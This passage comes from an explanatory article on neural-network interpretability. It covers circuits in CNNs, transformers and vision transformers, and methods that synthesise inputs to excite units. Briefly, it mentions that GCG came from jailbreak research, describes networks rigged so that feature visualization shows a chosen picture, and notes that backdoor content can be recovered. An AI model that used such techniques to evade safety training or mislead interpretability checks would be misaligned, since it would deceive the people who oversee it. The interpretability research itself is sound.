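| Early detectors firing on the path | Weighted sum | Output after bias and ReLU |
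|---|---|---|
| Arch detector at all five positions | 5 | 3 |
| Arch detector at three, because something hides part of the curve | 3 | 1 |
| Arch detector at three and cup detector at two, as on a wavy line | 1 | 0 |
| Cup detector at all five | −5 | 0 |

If the arch is two positions lower in the photograph, it misses this patch, but the layer also applies the same kernel two positions lower and gets 3 there. One grid of 25 numbers therefore describes how these two neurons interact at every position in any photograph.

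The real kernels have finer structure. If an early detector is tuned to a slightly different angle from the later one, its weights are often larger on the side of the curve that better matches its own angle. The kernels also rotate with the neurons, so the kernel for a curve at 90 degrees is approximately a rotated copy of the kernel for a curve at 0 degrees. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this symmetry equivariant. The symmetry greatly reduces the number of kernels a researcher has to read. If each family had ten neurons at evenly spaced angles, there would be 100 kernels between the two families, but apart from rotation each would depend only on the difference between two angles, so the researcher would need to understand only ten.

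However, the kernels in the published diagrams are approximations. Many of these neurons belong to branches of InceptionV1 that compress the channels into fewer channels before applying the 5 by 5 window. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between them. Suppose a compressed channel computes ReLU(a − b) from two early neurons, with a = 1 and b = 2. The network passes on 0, but the multiplied weights give −1. Each curve detector also has many small connections that nobody has explained.

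### A handwritten replacement

If people understand a circuit, they should be able to write its weights themselves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial version of the curve circuit with weights set by hand instead of by training. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. These neurons combine edges into lines and early curves, then combine those into full curve detectors. The natural circuit has roughly 50,000 weights, but a short program can replace it because so many of the weights repeat the same pattern at different angles.

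The researchers tested both versions on computer-drawn curves. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of curvatures and angles, but they performed less well with varied colours and textures. This suggests that the explanation covers the main method for finding curves but leaves out some of what makes the natural neurons reliable in photographs. The many small unexplained connections may contribute to that reliability.

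Writing a circuit's weights by hand is more demanding than describing the circuit, because a vague description doesn't determine any weights. The description "detects curves" would fit the examples in the table, but a programmer would also have to decide how the circuit should respond to a partly hidden arch. Even if the handwritten and learned circuits respond similarly to drawn curves, they may not work the same way, because different weights can produce similar responses. The learned kernels are better evidence that they do, since the handwritten weights follow a pattern that researchers had already seen in those kernels.

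### Late layers and long paths in a CNN

Circuits in later layers are harder to read. Olah estimated that by 2020 the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. If "early" means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, the group understood only about a quarter of the neurons in later layers well.

Reading the weights still worked for some deeper circuits. The mirrored pathways for dog heads facing left and right span four layers. Neurons for a head with a neck detect the head on the side where it belongs. At the end, a neuron combines the two pathways. Its weights spread outwards from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snout ends up in the same place. When the researchers removed the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified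 animals facing right, as expected from this reading of the weights.

The dog circuit has less repetition than the curve circuit. A curve can have any angle, so one pattern describes a whole family of neurons. Dogs mostly appear upright, so the dog neurons come in only left-facing and right-facing versions. Neurons for particular objects may have no rotated or mirrored versions, in which case a researcher has to read each neuron's weights separately.

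Circuits are also hard to read from the weights when they span many layers. If each neuron has ten important inputs, tracing back five layers from one neuron gives 100,000 paths. Each path also goes through a ReLU at every layer, so multiplying the weights along a path doesn't reliably give the effect of the first neuron on the last.

Connections between distant layers are easier to read from the weights in a transformer because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. If a neuron in layer 3 adds the vector w to the stream and a neuron in layer 30 responds to the direction v, the product v · w gives the strength of the direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They leave out indirect effects through the layers in between and a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer.

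### How an induction head copies a sequence

The best-known circuit in language models completes a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Its main part is an attention head called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it.

If W_OV stands for the product of W_O and W_V, the matrices that determine what a head copies, the head's output at position t is

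h(t) = Σ_s A(t,s) W_OV x_s.

Here x_s is the stream vector at position s, and s runs over t and all earlier positions. A second matrix, W_QK, gives each pair of positions a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into the proportions A(t,s), which add up to 1:

A(t,s) = exp(x_tᵀ W_QK x_s) / Σ_r exp(x_tᵀ W_QK x_r).

Take the text "Dursley Potters Dur", split into the five tokens "Dur", "sley", "Pot", "ters" and "Dur". The next token should be "sley". The model needs two heads in different layers to work this out:

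1. In the first layer, a head attends to the preceding token at every position and copies information about it. At position 2, the stream now contains both "sley" and a record that "Dur" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 compares the current token, "Dur", with these records. Position 2 matches.
3. The induction head copies "sley" from position 2, which raises the score of "sley" as the next token.

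Suppose the induction head gives position 2 a score of 4 and position 4 a score of 0, ignoring the other positions. Since e⁴ is 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, position 2 gets an attention weight of 54.6/55.6, or 0.98, and position 4 gets 0.02. If the text is instead "Potters Dursley Dur", the token "sley" is at position 4, so the scores swap, giving position 2 a weight of 0.02 and position 4 a weight of 0.98.

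The model's weights are the same for both texts, but the connection from position 2 to position 5 is about 50 times weaker in the second. In InceptionV1's curve circuit, by contrast, different photographs activate different neurons, but the weight between two neurons at a given distance never changes.

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still found the earlier occurrence of the current token and attended to the token after it. When a token has not appeared before, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing. Larger language models also form many induction heads.

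### What transformer weights reveal without an input

In a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, people can read a lot from the weights alone. They multiply W_QK on both sides by the token vectors to get a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token. They multiply W_OV by the token vectors and the final output matrix to get a second table of how much an attended token raises the score of each possible next token.

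Together, the tables describe patterns with three tokens. For example, when the current token is "K" and "Israel" appeared earlier, one head raises the score of "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. The tables also reveal mistakes. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", with a proportion of 0.5 each time, and "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" by 2. The head then adds 1 to the scores of both words in either case, so it correctly favors "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also favors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A single head can't avoid this, because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by looking at the weights.

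With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read in full, so researchers need summaries. One summary uses eigenvalues to test whether a head copies. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied. The test isn't conclusive. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own score by 1. In the two-layer model, however, both products for every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the explanation predicts for a head that matches tokens and then copies them.

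Even in these small models, the scores can be read from the weights, but the final proportions can't, because they depend on everything else in the text. A score of 4 gave a proportion of 98% against one competitor with a score of 0, but would give only about 5% against 999 such competitors.

Adding layers makes the problem much harder. A head can act on information that a head in an earlier layer has moved, so each pair of heads in different layers can behave like an additional head. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, which gives about 42 million such pairs. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of their parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought that the clearest way to make progress on MLP layers would require individually interpretable neurons, which researchers had also needed in InceptionV1.

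### Explaining one prompt at a time

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by explaining the model's output on a single prompt. They run the model once, record every attention proportion, and treat those proportions as constants. In an attention-only model with the rescaling steps left out, the output scores then become a linear function of the tokens, so researchers can divide each score exactly into contributions from individual tokens.

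MLP layers need a further step because they are nonlinear. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced them with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature i has a direction e_i that activates it and a direction d_i that it adds to the stream. If its strength on a given token is z_i, it directly contributes

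z_i · (d_i · e_j)

to a later feature j at the same position. The strength z_i depends on the input, but the product d_i · e_j is always the same. It plays the role of a weight in a CNN, with transcoder features in place of neurons.

If a head carries the information from position s to position t, the contribution becomes z_i · A(t,s) · (e_jᵀ W_OV d_i). Suppose z_i is 2 and the product in brackets is 0.5. In the first Dursley text, A is 0.98, so the contribution from position 2 is 0.98. In the second, A is 0.02, so the contribution would be 0.02 even if the same feature were active there.

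An attribution graph is a diagram of such contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the predicted token. Anthropic introduced a widely used version in 2025, with cross-layer transcoders whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers. The transcoders reproduce the MLP layers they replace only roughly. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports that its best cross-layer transcoder had an average of 79 active features and reached 59% token accuracy, consistent with Anthropic's results. To correct for such errors, a graph includes extra nodes for whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt. These nodes make the contributions add up correctly, but they are themselves unexplained.

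Fixing attention also leaves out part of the mechanism. For the Dursley text, the graph would show "sley" moving from position 2 to position 5, but not why the head attended to position 2. The graph would therefore omit the matching step that distinguishes an induction head from a simpler copying head.

Newer tools also analyse the attention scores. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. Features with strengths z_i and z_j contribute z_i z_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j). With 50 active features at each position, a single score has 2,500 of these terms. In the example, most of the score of 4 should come from the pair "the current token is Dur" and "the preceding token was Dur". Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' features, offers graphs of this type for the small open model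 Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs combine transcoders with a sparse replacement for the attention layers, called Lorsa, and list the features and pairs that contribute most to each attention score.

Researchers can explain a single prompt without transcoders. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), built circuits from SAE features and tested them on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The researchers also automated the method to find circuits for thousands of behaviours. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, using gradients to estimate each neuron's influence. If neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, this approach is simpler, because the graph describes the original model and needs no extra nodes for a replacement model's errors.

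### Changing the weights or taking them apart

An explanation of one prompt may not apply to the next. To find circuits that hold for every prompt, researchers would like a small set of fixed connections between features. The products d_i · e_j are fixed, but some of the large ones are only the interference that Turner, Wu and Batson described. *Sparsely Connected Cross Layer Transcoders* proposes training the transcoder so that most pairs of features have no connection. Researchers could then study a circuit without choosing an input or an arbitrary cut-off for ignoring weak connections. But the transcoder is still a substitute for the original model, and it may produce similar outputs through a simpler mechanism.

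OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers apply the same idea to the language model itself. Training forces nearly all the weights to zero, so each unit has only a few connections, which a person can trace directly without using a second network. However, the model was trained for this purpose and might have learned different methods from an ordinary model, which has every connection available.

Parameter decomposition, which includes the VPD method that Linsefors cites, splits the weights of an ordinary trained model into simpler parts. A simple version writes each weight matrix as a sum of components,

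W = u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ + …,

where component c responds to inputs along v_c and writes the direction u_c. Training looks for components such that each input needs only a few of them and removing the rest barely changes the output. As an invented example, suppose a head copies both names and numbers. If the decomposition finds a component for each, someone could delete the number component without affecting a text that contains only names.

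The components stay the same for every input, as the curve kernels do, and the input determines only which of them matter. But different sets of components can add up to the same weights. A 2 by 2 identity matrix is the sum of one component for each axis, and also of two components at 45 degrees to the axes. The choice between such sets has to rest on the requirement that each input need few components. If names and numbers nearly always appeared together, that requirement would give little reason to separate them.

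### Circuits of features in vision transformers

These methods have since returned to images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies cross-layer transcoders to vision transformers, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds circuits from SAE features in the residual stream. In the second study, the researchers estimated the importance of a connection from feature u to a later feature d with the formula

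I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀),

where m is the score of the predicted class and u₀ is the feature's median value. If u is 2 above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the class score by 3, the connection's importance is 3. Working backwards from the last layer, the researchers kept the features with the most important connections to those they had already selected.

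One circuit in a vision transformer closely resembles the one in InceptionV1. Colour-contrast features in the first layer combine to form a line detector, line detectors form a curve detector, and line and curve detectors together form a detector for the upper half of a round shape. Images therefore seem to influence both the features a network learns and the steps by which it builds them.

The resemblance has limits. The researchers averaged each feature over all the patches in the image, partly to keep the circuits small and partly to get explanations like those for CNNs. The average shows that lines contribute to curves but not where the lines have to be. Five line segments along an arch and five scattered around the image could have the same average, yet in InceptionV1 the arrangement of the segments was the most informative part of the kernel. The method also bypasses the attention and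 MLP layers and captures their effects only through gradients, so it doesn't show how attention combines the segments.

Vision transformers also lack some of the regularity that makes a CNN easy to read. One first-layer feature detects an L-shaped corner only if the corner fits within a single patch. InceptionV1 slides its windows across the image in small steps, so it has no patch boundaries. The transformer must also learn to use position. Its early layers contain features for particular rows, columns and patches, and some of these combine into a feature for the left side of an object.

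The researchers tested whether their circuits account for the model's predictions by keeping only the selected features and setting the others to their median values. A faithfulness of 100% means that the circuit fully recovers the class score. The figures below are averages over circuits of different sizes, with the same search method for features and for raw units:

| Model | Circuits of raw units | Circuits of SAE features | Random SAE features |
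|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 61.4% | 94.1% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% | 27.0% |

The SAE features have a clear advantage over the raw units, but the raw units again appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues' results for language models suggest that a circuit of MLP neurons might do much better than these units. The SAE features also relied on a correction for the noisy gradients of vision transformers. Without it, their faithfulness in the supervised model was 74.2%.

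The researchers also used the circuits to remove misleading features for seven ImageNet classes. The circuit for "freight car", for example, included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in photographs. Removing these features made the model better at telling images of the real object from images with only the misleading clue, raising a standard measure of this ability from 0.854 to 0.904. Its overall accuracy barely changed.

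### Circuits of connections in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, treated whole attention heads and MLP layers as units and looked for the connections between them that matter. They paired each photograph with a copy in which an image-editing model had removed the object and filled in the background. Starting with every connection in place, they went through the connections one at a time, replacing the information each carried with information from the edited photograph. If the score for the correct class hardly changed, they left the connection disconnected. This is a form of activation patching, which researchers had already used to find circuits in language models.

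In a base-size vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified the target class almost perfectly. The strongest competing method, adapted from language models, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and in this study all the heads in a layer share one input node. This gives about 2,000 connections in total, so each circuit keeps at most about 200.

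Accuracy on a single class is a lenient test, because a circuit that identifies every corgi might also label other dogs as corgis. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by joining the circuits for two classes and showing that the combination can tell the classes apart without further training. Circuits for similar classes also overlap more. For example, the circuit for one breed of corgi shares many more connections with the circuit for the other breed than with the one for a revolver.

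Żukowska and colleagues' experiments with misleading text are stronger evidence that the circuits matter. CLIP models sometimes classify an object by words written on the picture. The researchers found the connections responsible and suppressed the signal they carry. For large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. When the text was in a border around the picture, the defence worked about as well, but accuracy on ordinary images fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

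No class had a single correct circuit. Circuits found from different photographs of the same class overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. At 0.6, two 200-connection circuits share 150 connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to backup routes in the model. The search procedure would make such routes look like different circuits, because if two connections carry the same information, it can remove whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential.

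The circuits also reveal less about each connection than InceptionV1's kernels do. A kernel contains 25 numbers that link two neurons with known meanings. A connection in this study carries a vector of 768 numbers for every patch, often between MLP layers with thousands of neurons each. The circuit shows that this information matters and where it travels, but not what it represents. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking inside the connections for the neurons that carry the most interpretable information, which would again require a reliable description of each neuron.

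## Synthesizing an input that excites a unit

To understand a circuit, researchers need to know what its units respond to. For InceptionV1, they learned much of this from images synthesized to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualization or activation maximization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) relates it to a method in neuroscience, where researchers look for the stimulus that makes a particular brain cell fire most. Feature visualization became one of the main tools for studying image networks, but for years nobody could make it work reliably on text.

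### Gradient ascent on pixels

Training keeps the inputs fixed and changes the network's weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. It usually starts from random noise. For every pixel, the program computes whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the neuron's activation, and by how much. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

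x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where x is the image, a is the activation and η is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, repeated this for 2,560 steps. They usually maximised a neuron's activation at all positions at once.

If every photograph that excites a neuron shows dogs on lawns, the neuron might detect dogs or grass. A synthesised image can separate what excites the neuron from whatever usually accompanies it, as with the curve detectors.

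However, the simple procedure mostly produces fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron more than anything in a photograph would. This is partly because some of the network's layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient. The objective also doesn't require the result to look like a real image.

An invented neuron shows how this happens and how two of the standard remedies work. The neuron receives a strip of eight pixels, each between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and its weights are 0.25, −2.75, 0.25, −2.75, 2.75, −0.25, 2.75 and −0.25. Four black pixels followed by four white ones produce an output of 10, so in photographs, which contain many edges and few one-pixel stripes, the neuron works as an edge detector. But pixels that alternate between white and black, starting with white, produce 12, the highest output possible.

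| Strip | Activation | With a smoothness penalty | Averaged with a one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel stripes | 12 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Single edge | 10 | 9.6 | 7.25 |

The smoothness penalty subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The stripes have seven differences of 2 and lose 2.8, while the edge has one and loses 0.4. But the penalty also counts against real edges and fine textures that a neuron may detect.

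Before every step, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert randomly moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again. Only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes can build up. For example, shifting the stripes by one pixel swaps black and white and changes the activation before the ReLU from 12 to −12, while the shifted edge still gives 4.5.

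The third remedy changes how the program represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross it once to fine ones that alternate every pixel or two. Instead of adjusting each pixel, the program adjusts a number for each wave, then multiplies it by a fixed factor to get the wave's strength. The factor is smaller for fine waves because they are weak in photographs. Suppose it is 1/k for a wave with k cycles across the image. Gradient ascent then changes that wave's number by 1/k as much, and each change has 1/k of the effect on the image. A wave with 10 cycles therefore grows 100 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, if the neuron is equally sensitive to both.

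This change of representation does not affect which image scores highest, but it changes the path the search takes. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. Longer runs continue to improve the result, which suggests that speed matters, but the method reduces fine patterns even without the other remedies.

A single image may also show only part of what a neuron responds to. For neuron 143 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4a, the first image showed eyes and downward curves, suggesting the top of a dog's head. The researchers generated several more images together, with a reward for differing from each other. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur, and photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But the reward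 for variety can introduce irrelevant details, since adding a stray eye is an easy way to make an image different. Cammarata blames stray details in synthesised images for part of the mistaken reading of 4e:55.

### Why the recipe fails for text

A pixel can change gradually from green to red, with a valid image at every step, but a sentence can only change in whole words. A search that goes from "he kicked the bucket" to "he passed away" one word at a time might go through "he passed the bucket", which has nothing to do with dying, so a neuron that detects ways of saying someone died would stop firing at that step.

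There are too many token sequences to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

Researchers can instead run gradient ascent on the token vectors, but the best vector may not belong to any token. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron adds the two coordinates. The best vector of length 1 is roughly (0.71, 0.71), which gives an activation of 1.41, while either token gives only 1.

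Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, found a much larger gap in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They optimised one input vector for each of 924 units, which are coordinates of a layer's output. These coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best token in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000.

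Replacing an optimised vector with the closest real word doesn't help. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.124. In BERT, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". The closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15 to a given vector, so the optimised vectors were hardly close to any word. For 99.7% of the units, another word excited the unit more than the closest word did.

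Words reach only 3% of the possible activation of these units. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that words therefore give an unfaithful picture of what the units encode. This doesn't follow, because BERT receives only tokens when it processes text, so the rest of the range may have no role, like the one-pixel stripes that excite the edge detector. The measurement is better evidence that a search for text that excites a unit has to stay close to real tokens.

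### Mixing words and then choosing

*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) starts with a mix of words at each position and gradually narrows it to one. The network receives a weighted average of all the word vectors at each position, with weights that add up to 1. The program divides each word's score by a number called the temperature before converting the scores to weights. If two words score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at temperature 0.1. The search starts at a high temperature and lowers it until one word dominates at each position. The method, known as the Gumbel-softmax trick, also adds random noise to the scores so that the search tries different words.

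The test used a small network trained on about 566,000 image captions. One half of the network predicted the next word, and the other half predicted what the described scene looked like. The synthesized five-word phrases excited the chosen units more than the best phrases from the captions did. For the output unit that predicts the word "race", the best caption phrase was "finish line at a horse", which produced an activation of 9.45. The synthesized phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32 and showed that the unit also responds to motorbikes.

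The synthesised phrases also separated the words that excite a unit from words that merely accompany them. In real captions, "pizza" and "sandwich" come with words such as "a" and "and". The phrases for the visual half of the network rarely contained such words, which suggests that this half ignores them. Phrases for the other half sometimes included them where grammar required, as in "under an" for a unit that predicts "umbrella".

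The method worked much less well on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most excited the chosen unit. The search often ended with a lower activation than the starting sentence had produced, even though it could have left that sentence unchanged. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish. Changing only one word succeeded more often than changing the whole sentence, but it still sometimes failed.

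Bäuerle and Wexler identified two likely reasons why the search can fail. In one search, the word "hands" would have excited the unit most, but the program gave it a low weight while still mixing words. By the time the temperature had fallen, only a few word fragments remained, and none excited the unit much. Another unit responded strongly to "for" but hardly at all to the words with the most similar vectors. A gradient helps little here, because the unit's response hardly rises as the search approaches the right word.

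Recovering a known sentence from the activations of an entire layer worked better, especially for early layers. In some layers the search returned words with similar meanings, such as "venues" for "sites". The search has hundreds of numbers to match in a whole layer, but only one in a single unit.

### Swapping real tokens

The next advance, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), came from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. GCG uses the gradient only to suggest token replacements. If g is the gradient at some position, replacing a token whose vector is e with one whose vector is e′ should change the activation by about g · (e′ − e). GCG lists the most promising replacements for each position, runs the model on a random selection of them and keeps the best prompt. Every prompt it tries consists of real tokens, so it never has to convert a vector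 back into a token.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG to favour readable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization or EPO, maximises

a(t) − λ · H(t),

where a(t) is the activation for prompt t and H(t) measures how surprising a language model finds its tokens on average. A larger λ gives more weight to fluency. The method runs eight searches side by side, each with a different λ, and lets them exchange prompts.

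One neuron in layer 10 of the open model Pythia-12B responds to phrases that introduce examples. The readable sentence "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" gives an activation of 7.34 and a surprise of 3.48, close to the average surprise of 3.7 for ordinary text. A jumble of fragments that ends in "example," gives an activation of 10.16 and a surprise of 8.16. When the score is activation minus λ times surprise, the jumble scores higher at λ = 0.1, by 9.34 to 6.99, but the readable sentence scores higher at λ = 1, by 3.86 to 2.00.

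The search found triggers that would rarely appear in a corpus. The neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and the Spanish "ejemplo", and "i.e. for example" excites it more than "i.e." or "for example" alone. At a surprise of about 4, the synthesised prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of text.

These prompts show only what excites the neuron most strongly. Below an activation of 5, many unrelated prompts excited it too. The role of a neuron in layer 3 remained unclear even at its highest activations, which came from numbered lists, words for components and the word "depending". The results also varied with the random starting prompt. In 60 runs on the example neuron, the best activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

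Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that matched random directions in the residual stream. With no limit on how surprising the text could be, EPO's prompts easily beat the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text. When the prompts had to be reasonably fluent, the real passages did slightly better.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found in *ContextBench* that it was hard to get text that was both fluent and highly activating from existing methods, and improved EPO in two ways. In one, a language model regularly suggests new variations of the prompts. In the other, the program keeps the tokens that excite the feature most and has a second model rewrite the words around them.

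Fluency may matter less for understanding a unit than researchers in this area assumed. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) compared four search methods in *ADAPT*, using 486 SAE features from the small model Gemma 2 2B. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached on difficult features and didn't make the prompts easier to understand. Three raters scored the prompts for 60 features on a scale of 1 to 5. Even without the penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to get better scores (correlation 0.645).

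An unrestricted search over pixels ends in noise, but many of the strongest prompts here were readable even though the search did not require fluency. This may be partly because each token already has meaning, so restricting a search to tokens has some of the effect that smoothness penalties have on images. SAE features may also be easier to capture in a prompt than neurons, because training encourages each feature to respond to few things. The raters also saw a description of the feature and its strongest corpus examples with each prompt, so they had the easier task of recognising a known pattern rather than working out an unknown one.

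The same experiments showed why token swaps often get stuck. Replacements the gradient ranked highly were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than lower-ranked ones, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. Cardoso and colleagues therefore build several prompts by adding likely tokens and keeping the best results before they start swapping. Their method reached higher activations than GCG for 70.4% of features and than EPO for 78.6%.

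### Language models as writers

Researchers can train a language model to write inputs that excite any given unit, which avoids a separate search for each one. Feng (2026) trained such a model by reinforcement learning in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. The model receives a direction in another model's residual stream and writes a text. Its reward is the cosine similarity between that direction and the activations the text produces. The training needs no human labels, and anyone can check whether a text excites the direction by running it through the model under study.

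The trained writer activated 89% of the SAE features it had not seen in training. It also outperformed corpus search at recovering the hidden content of backdoors, which are behaviours secretly trained into a model. For most of the languages and subjects held out from its training, its texts matched the directions better than the best passages from a corpus of 10 million tokens. A larger corpus would be harder to beat, and the one Goodfire searched for its neurons was a thousand times larger.

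Tigges and colleagues used a language model differently, to test their neuron descriptions. They gave the model only a description and asked it to write text that would make the neuron fire. The resulting texts excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This success is better evidence of understanding than success with GCG would be, because GCG follows the neuron's gradient and can succeed even if nobody knows what the neuron detects. If a description had named the wrong subject, the texts would probably have failed to excite the neuron.

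A text written from a description of a neuron can excite the neuron even if the description is incomplete. If a neuron fires for both Colorado and tornadoes, a description that mentions only Colorado is enough to write a text that excites it. A description that is too broad might also pass if the writer tries many subjects and keeps the best result. Very high activations can also come from combining several triggers, as in "i.e. for example", so they may not reveal much about how the neuron behaves in ordinary text.

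### How much the pictures were worth

For several years, nobody had measured how well synthesised images help people predict what InceptionV1's neurons will do. In 2021, Borowski and colleagues showed participants either synthesised images or dataset photographs that strongly excited a unit, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%.

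This comparison may favour photographs, because participants had to judge photographs and could look for similar ones. Synthesised images are supposed to be better at showing what causes a unit to fire. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in a separate study the same year. They covered different patches of a photograph and asked people which covered patch changed the unit's activation more. Synthesised images raised accuracy from about 60% to a little under 70%, but photographs helped about as much.

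Feature visualization can also be completely misleading. Researchers have built networks in which the method produces a picture of their choice. They add a circuit that distinguishes synthesised images from photographs. The unit behaves normally on photographs, but when an image looks synthesised, a second circuit controls the unit, and its gradient steers the search to the chosen picture. This works because the search starts from noise and never has to pass through anything resembling a photograph. Nobody suspects that InceptionV1 contains such a circuit, but the same researchers found that ordinary networks also process synthesised images quite differently from photographs. The pictures may therefore reveal little about a unit's normal behaviour even when nobody has tampered with the network.

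### Sampling images instead of finding the maximum

A deeper problem may be the search for a single best image. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. Zhou and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring image can be just as untypical of what a feature responds to. They propose to sample images from the distribution

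q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation and β controls how strongly activation counts. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

An invented example with β = 1 shows the effect:

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share of samples |
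|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the feature | 90% | 0 | 42.6% |
| Weak example | 9% | 2 | 31.5% |
| Strong example | 1% | 4 | 25.9% |
| Meaningless fine pattern | 1 in a trillion | 10 | About 1 in 100 million |

Unrestricted gradient ascent would produce the fine pattern. A search for the photographs that most excite the unit would return only strong examples. Sampling gives both weak and strong examples, and almost never the fine pattern. A higher β would reduce the number of unrelated images, but at a high enough β the fine pattern would dominate.

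Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from it step by step. At each step, they also push the image slightly in the direction that raises the feature's activation. They tested this method on 100 transcoder features from the image model DINOv3, and compared it with a recent form of activation maximization and a method that searches for a text prompt to give an image generator. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly four images per feature from each method shared a theme, without knowing which method had made them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the human raters gave an average of 2.92 to Zhou and colleagues' images, 1.92 to those from activation maximization, and 1.95 to those from the prompt search. All three methods produced similar activations.

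The rating study left out the photographs that activate the feature most strongly, although such photographs had beaten synthesised images in 2021. The raters also did not have to predict activations, so a high score means that the images looked coherent, not necessarily that they taught anyone what the feature does. A diffusion model naturally produces coherent pictures. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that with a strong model of natural images, it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Zhou and colleagues accept that their method may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

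### When real examples mislead

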